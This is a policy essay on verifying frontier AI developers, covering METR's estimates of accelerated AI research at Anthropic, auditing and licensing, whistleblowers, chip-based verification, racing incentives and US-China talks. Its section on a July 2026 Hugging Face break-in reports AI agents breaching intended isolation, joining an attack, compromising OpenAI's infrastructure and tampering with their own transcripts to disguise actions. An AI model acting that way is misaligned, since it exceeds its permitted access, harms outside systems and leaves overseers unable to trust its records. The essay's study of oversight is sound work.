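METR estimated that models' scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

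When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

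Access to internal data affected whether AI progress appeared to be accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that hard to defend. An outsider without those scores would have given a regulator a more reassuring answer.

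METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version was much less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

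METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. These conclusions suggest that METR was willing to report findings Anthropic would not welcome.

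The public can't check most of the reasoning, though. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Among other things, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might stop research from accelerating further. METR saw no obvious bottleneck, but readers can't check that judgment without the analysis.

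Anthropic has a fair reason not to publish the evidence, since doing so might help competitors go faster and defeat the purpose of the exercise. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. It would be better to have a permanent arrangement in which a public agency receives the full report in confidence and can question the evaluators. That would not help outside scientists, but the people deciding whether development may continue would at least see the evidence.

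In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove. She therefore says evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. This is a good argument about claims such as "our model is aligned". It applies much less to commitments such as Anthropic's promise not to use a new frontier model for certain research for 14 days, which somebody could check from usage logs.

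### What investigators could see after the Hugging Face break-in

After an incident, the checker already knows that something went wrong and has to reconstruct what happened. In the July 2026 break-in to Hugging Face's systems, AI agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and hundreds of them joined the attack. OpenAI invited in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood.

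METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of an investigation at OpenAI. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators' drafts raised questions about gaps in the data, and OpenAI asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 full transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI staff also answered questions and collected further data on request. The investigators could use this material to trace how the agents organised themselves and why they joined in.

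But OpenAI set the investigation's scope. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. According to Fortune (2026), that report covers the period before the attack and the days after it. The public depends on OpenAI for information about those periods and about whether the repairs worked.

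Even within the agreed period, the records missed a small fraction of the agents' activity. The investigators had so much data that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Agents in the incident had also tampered with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Anyone checking compliance therefore needs logs that the models cannot alter. METR argued in October that developers should protect monitoring records as carefully as they protect critical security systems.

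OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it let the investigators quote only 30 short extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report had used more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it had noted in the text. In a footnote, METR added that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry, because it would not have depended on an invitation.

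In July, METR said that a thorough investigation would need to let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. Searching the training data matters most for deciding whether a developer may build more capable AI, because it could show whether the developer had warning signs before the incident. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation excluded that question.

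### Licensed auditors and California's two bills

Licensing would let a government decide who is qualified to check AI developers without having to employ all the checkers itself. California's legislature passed two bills on this in 2026. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations able to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. Lehane announced OpenAI's support for both bills on 9 September, while they were on their way to Governor Newsom.

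SB 813 addresses assessors' competence, since a developer could otherwise hire a friendly firm that knows little about frontier models. AB 1405 covers auditors' conduct, including whether they are independent of the companies they audit. As described, neither bill includes a power to stop a model. OpenAI would prefer Congress to set one national standard for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. This is sensible because there are few frontier developers and their secrets could be dangerous.

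A licensed assessor can still have a financial reason to be lenient. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed huge debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would probably disqualify an assessor that also earns money by helping customers use the developer's models.

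An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a stronger remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for a random half of 473 factories to have randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and whose work was randomly rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

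Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Assigning them at random would require a reasonable number of qualified auditors, but very few organisations can currently assess a frontier model. Rechecking a sample of the auditors' work would still be possible.

### Government examiners

Of the checkers listed, only government examiners can have both a legal right of entry and the power to stop work, and only if a legislature grants them both. The main American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), currently has neither and relies on developers' consent.

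The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has little money for the work that most federal plans would give it. Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. That would be a large increase for the agency but a small sum for the industry, where the Hugging Face investigation alone used $400,000 of computing in six working days.

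The UK's AI Security Institute is closer to the size IFP has in mind. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, probably the largest government team of its kind. It too has relied on voluntary access, so more money would not have extended the three days of access it had to Claude Opus 4.6.

Officials have conflicts of interest of their own. A government that wants a model for its armed forces may not want to find fault with it, and one that has promised fast growth may not want to announce a delay. Agencies can make this worse by classifying their findings. Embedded evaluators who publish their conclusions would therefore still be useful alongside government examiners, since either could contradict the other.

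### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a secret training run that is missing from the logs given to the auditors. Employees can also tell outsiders when a test result is technically accurate but misleading, as someone at Alder might have done about the 30 reused attempts.

Employees who want to speak out about an AI company can face a large financial loss. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back former employees' shares.

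California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a forbidden training run would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. IFP recommends adding federal protections. Whistleblowers make it riskier for a company to cheat, but a regulator can't depend on them, because a lack of reports may mean only that employees are afraid.

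### How states could check each other

An agreement between the United States and China would need checks that do not depend on trust. Neither government would let the other's officials read its companies' research, so most proposals start with chips, which are physical, expensive and made in very few factories.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan, by Scher and colleagues, would have governments first locate existing chips. They would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence and data on electricity use, and could demand inspections at short notice. They would then track new chips from the factory so that nobody could smuggle them out of the system. Monitors at each large facility would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

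Yonadav Shavit of Harvard worked out in 2023 how inspectors might check a training run without watching all of it. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. If 1% of the declared chips had done forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those that had.

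This works only for chips that inspectors know about. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments responded by negotiating wider rights of access. A data centre could be hidden in the same way, so the plan includes electricity monitoring and whistleblowers.

Reinforcement learning could also be hard to detect. Much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which can look much like a model answering customers. An inspector who saw only the pattern of activity on the chips might not notice that the developer was using the answers to improve the model.

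Hidden training becomes easier each year as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, that requirement falls to a third each year, and a violator wants to train a similar model in 90 days on H100s running at half speed.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 25,700 | 36 megawatts |
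| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 35 | 0.05 megawatts |

A training run today uses as much electricity as a town and would be hard to hide from a satellite or a power company. In six years, training an equally capable model would use less electricity than a typical supermarket. Within seven years, it would fit on 16 chips, the largest cluster that the plan would leave unmonitored. Newer chips would shorten that time, though progress in efficiency may also slow.

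Governments could respond by lowering the limits, which would put more and more ordinary computing under inspection, or by restricting the research that produces the gains, as Scher and colleagues propose. Research is much harder to verify than chips. A better training method may fit in a few pages and be undetectable from electricity use, so inspectors would depend on interviews with scientists and on informants.

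Much of the verification technology still has to be built. IFP wants CAISI and industry to form a consortium that would develop verification tools, test them on real hardware and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This work would be worth starting before anyone agrees on a limit, because governments that distrust each other are unlikely to sign an agreement if they can't check compliance.

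## Whether the rules would hold under competition

A company may decide that the gain from breaking a limit is worth the risk, even if inspectors can catch it. Axios called the leading developers' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### Two companies at a limit

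Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented rivals, have agreed to stop at a capability threshold until both have shown that their safeguards work. Each can hold back or race ahead. The table shows what each outcome is worth to Alder, in billions of dollars. The same figures apply to Birch with the roles reversed.

| | Alder holds back | Alder races, caring only about profit | Alder races, but also fears a disaster |
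|---|---|---|---|
| Birch holds back | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Birch races | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Racing earns Alder 10 more whatever Birch does, so Alder will race if it cares only about profit. The same is true of Birch, so both race and get 10 each, although they would get 20 each if neither raced. Promising not to race doesn't change this, because each company still gains 10 by breaking the promise.

The last column describes managers who worry about what their own model might do. This worry lowers the value of racing by 15 if Birch holds back, because Alder alone would be creating the danger. It lowers the value by only 5 if Birch races, because much of the danger would exist anyway. Alder now holds back if it is sure Birch will (20 against 15), but it still races if it expects Birch to race (5 against 0). If q is the chance that Birch holds back, holding back is worth 20q and racing is worth 15q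 + 5(1 − q), so Alder holds back when q is above 50%.

Profit-minded companies need penalties to keep them to the rules, but companies that are afraid of their rivals mainly need good evidence about what the others are doing. Embedded evaluators who report publicly might be enough to hold an agreement together among these fearful companies.

Repetition can also help the rules hold. If Alder races once and Birch then races in every later round, Alder gains 10 now and loses 10 in each round that follows. Alder does better by holding back as long as the chance of another round is always above 50%. The AI Futures Project thinks that risk assessments trusted by every company could create a repeated game of this kind and let the companies slow down step by step, though it warns that a single defector could send everyone back to racing. The logic also fails if Alder believes that one burst of racing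 would win the contest for good, a belief that recursive self-improvement makes more plausible.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose Alder can cross the limit secretly and gain 10, and that being caught would cost it 40 in fines, lost contracts and suspended models. If Alder keeps the 10 either way, its expected gain from cheating is 10 − 40p, where p is the chance of being caught. Alder does better by complying only when p is above 25%.

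That figure rises with the size of the prize, but more slowly if the regulator also takes away whatever Alder gained, for example by making it delete the model.

| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if Alder keeps the gain | Detection needed if Alder loses the gain when caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 20% |
| 30 | 75% | 43% |
| 50 | Impossible, even at 100% | 56% |

The real prizes in AI are very large. Basu reported in September that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an order for 90 days would owe at most $900 million for that violation. A rise of less than 0.07% in OpenAI's value would cover that penalty. The bill's prison terms and its orders suspending models would probably deter more, because a company could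 not offset them with a larger financial gain.

Companies might also doubt that a government would impose the full penalty. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so punishing a leading developer could hurt the savings of many voters.

Deterrence also depends on how long a violation must last. If it has to last six months to be worth 10, and inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, they have about a 26% chance of catching it, which is just enough to deter it. If AI speeds up research so much that Alder can make the same gain in one month, the chance falls to 5%. A system of checks that works today could therefore fail once AI starts to improve itself quickly, unless inspectors get faster too.

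### What the companies did after September 2026

The chief executives' offers fit this picture fairly well. Amodei attached no conditions to embedded evaluators, but his limits on speed depended on the other companies and on government help with the legal obstacles. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Neither man promised to stop at a capability threshold if the other continued.

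A company can admit evaluators without losing its lead, so this is the step one would expect competitors to take alone. It is also a sensible place to start, because it raises the chance of catching anyone who breaks a later agreement.

Companies kept releasing new models. On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, OpenAI launched several products, including a personal assistant. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that same month, about two months after shelving version 6.1. Training slowed more than releases did, but only for weeks at a time. OpenAI's September suspension lasted about eleven days, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody outside the companies knows what their schedules would have been otherwise.

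Still, a company that cared only about profit would not have paused at all, and Anthropic paused without a matching promise from any rival. OpenAI gave up a product launch, and Altman postponed its stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it kept seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Amodei explains such restraint as part of what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, holding back alone is worth more than the 0 in the table. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

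Altman's quick acceptance of embedded evaluators supports Amodei, but the access OpenAI granted in November fell short of what Altman had pledged. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Fear and concern for reputation seem enough to make companies keep taking precautions that delay them by a few weeks, at least after a frightening summer. Nothing since September shows that the same motives would make a company accept a delay long enough to lose its lead.

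### The China objection

"You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the remark.

The objection is strong even for somebody who takes the dangers of AI seriously. An American regulator can punish Alder but not a laboratory in Beijing, so the penalty that gives Alder a reason to comply would not deter the Beijing laboratory. If that laboratory builds the same dangerous model a few months later, the world faces the same danger from a developer that met no American standard, and the United States has less capable AI to defend itself with. If AI is by then doing most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. Amodei accepts much of this, and he rejects a pause partly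 because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Open-weight models would make the rules harder to sustain. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July and published the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. No government can recall weights once they are public. The Center for American Progress says the Trump administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its non-public framework for reviewing frontier models. American companies therefore face restrictions in the United States that Chinese companies do not.

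In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead over China at about four to eight months. If every American company took a six-week delay like Anthropic's while Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. A nine-month halt would use up all of it.

### Whether slower American companies would mean slower Chinese ones

If the rules slowed American companies, Chinese companies would probably slow down too. They train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and use methods that American researchers discovered. If American companies had weaker models, there would be less to copy or steal.

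The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, even though they are only four to eight months behind. Both figures can be right only if Chinese progress slowed to between a third and two-thirds of its present speed. If the American lead were six months and Chinese progress slowed to half speed, a six-month American halt would reduce the lead to three months.

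That estimate depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying, which is disputed. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If copying is the main reason China keeps up, slowing the American frontier would slow China too, so American officials who make this claim have a weaker case against pausing.

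The effect would take time, because Chinese companies could keep learning from models already on sale. It would also depend on the stage at which the rules stopped a model. Holding a model back from release stops customers from distilling it but leaves it on the company's servers, where it could be stolen. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a foreign state, so racing might give China the most capable models soon after they are built. It suggests that slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when AI surpasses people.

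Chip controls could lengthen the time available. On 19 November a new American rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese laboratories had used such centres abroad to get around import limits. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to these centres. Amodei wants to keep export controls and negotiate at the same time. The controls give the United States more time to pace its AI development alone, but they also make an agreement harder to reach because Beijing regards them as an attempt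 to hold China back.

The AI Futures Project also replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. This would work only if officials noticed Chinese progress and lifted the limit well before the lead was gone, because a new pretraining run takes weeks or months.

The China objection is convincing against a long halt by the United States alone, but much weaker against a gate that delays a model by weeks or a few months, particularly if the developer uses the time to improve its security. However, no American gate would stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model. That would take an agreement or restraint by the company. Moonshot has shown a little restraint. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that removing cyberattack material from training had cut the model's score on a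 hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Whether China would refuse to pause, as Bessent predicts, depends on how its government sees its own interests. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that out-of-control AI could threaten its rule. The party probably believes it can manage its own laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. That gives Beijing a selfish reason to talk even before the two sides trust each other.

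The think tank published five proposals before the September talks. After Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments made announcements that partly met two of them. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements side by side.

| Proposal | What the governments announced in September |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | A communication channel for AI incidents |
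| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | Nothing |
| A regular working group on pacing | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no mention of pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | Nothing |
| A statement by both presidents on loss of control and pacing | Nothing |

The two governments published almost identical wording, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither text limits what developers may build. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House had not specified what would count as an incident. A country that had lost control of a model could therefore decide it had nothing to report. The science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

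In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

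The most specific result of the talks concerned military AI. Bessent said in an interview the next day that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. Even a detailed agreement would govern how armies use AI without limiting how capable a model anyone may build.

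In public, China has been asking for common rules and the United States has been refusing global ones, contrary to what Bessent's remark suggests. But China gives up little by asking. Wang did not offer to limit Chinese companies, and a government that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that slow the leader.

### What a wider agreement could contain

Amodei's September essay ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Governments would find it harder to agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to accept a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In terms of the payoff table, a government gives up almost nothing by accepting the ban, but under a speed limit it has to worry about what the other side is doing in secret.

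Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Those treaties show that rivals who distrust each other can still have a motive to accept limits. But limits on AI would be harder to verify, because American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, while no satellite can detect a better training method.

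OpenAI has also called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The company reasoned that AI doing AI research will come to determine the pace of progress. It expected AI systems to be doing a significant share of its own research by March 2028, which suggests roughly how soon such a body would be needed.

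The Center for American Progress would start smaller, with American officials briefing their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face break-in, answering their questions, and then asking directly whether China is open to pacing. It also wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and control. It sees a case for the United States sharing some safety practices even if China does not reciprocate, because a Chinese model that nobody can control would endanger Americans too. Sharing is a good idea for monitoring and containment methods, but it is riskier for alignment methods that also make a model more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into successful products.

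Domestic rules might make an agreement easier to reach. Before the September talks, Chinese state television set out what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. One was that both sides distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition. Another was that the United States first prove that its rules bind its own companies, by publishing how it identifies dangerous models and having outsiders audit the companies. The think tank believes Washington has already done much of this, since several states are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. But the administration still hasn't published its framework for reviewing frontier models, so Chinese officials can't tell what American companies must do before releasing one.
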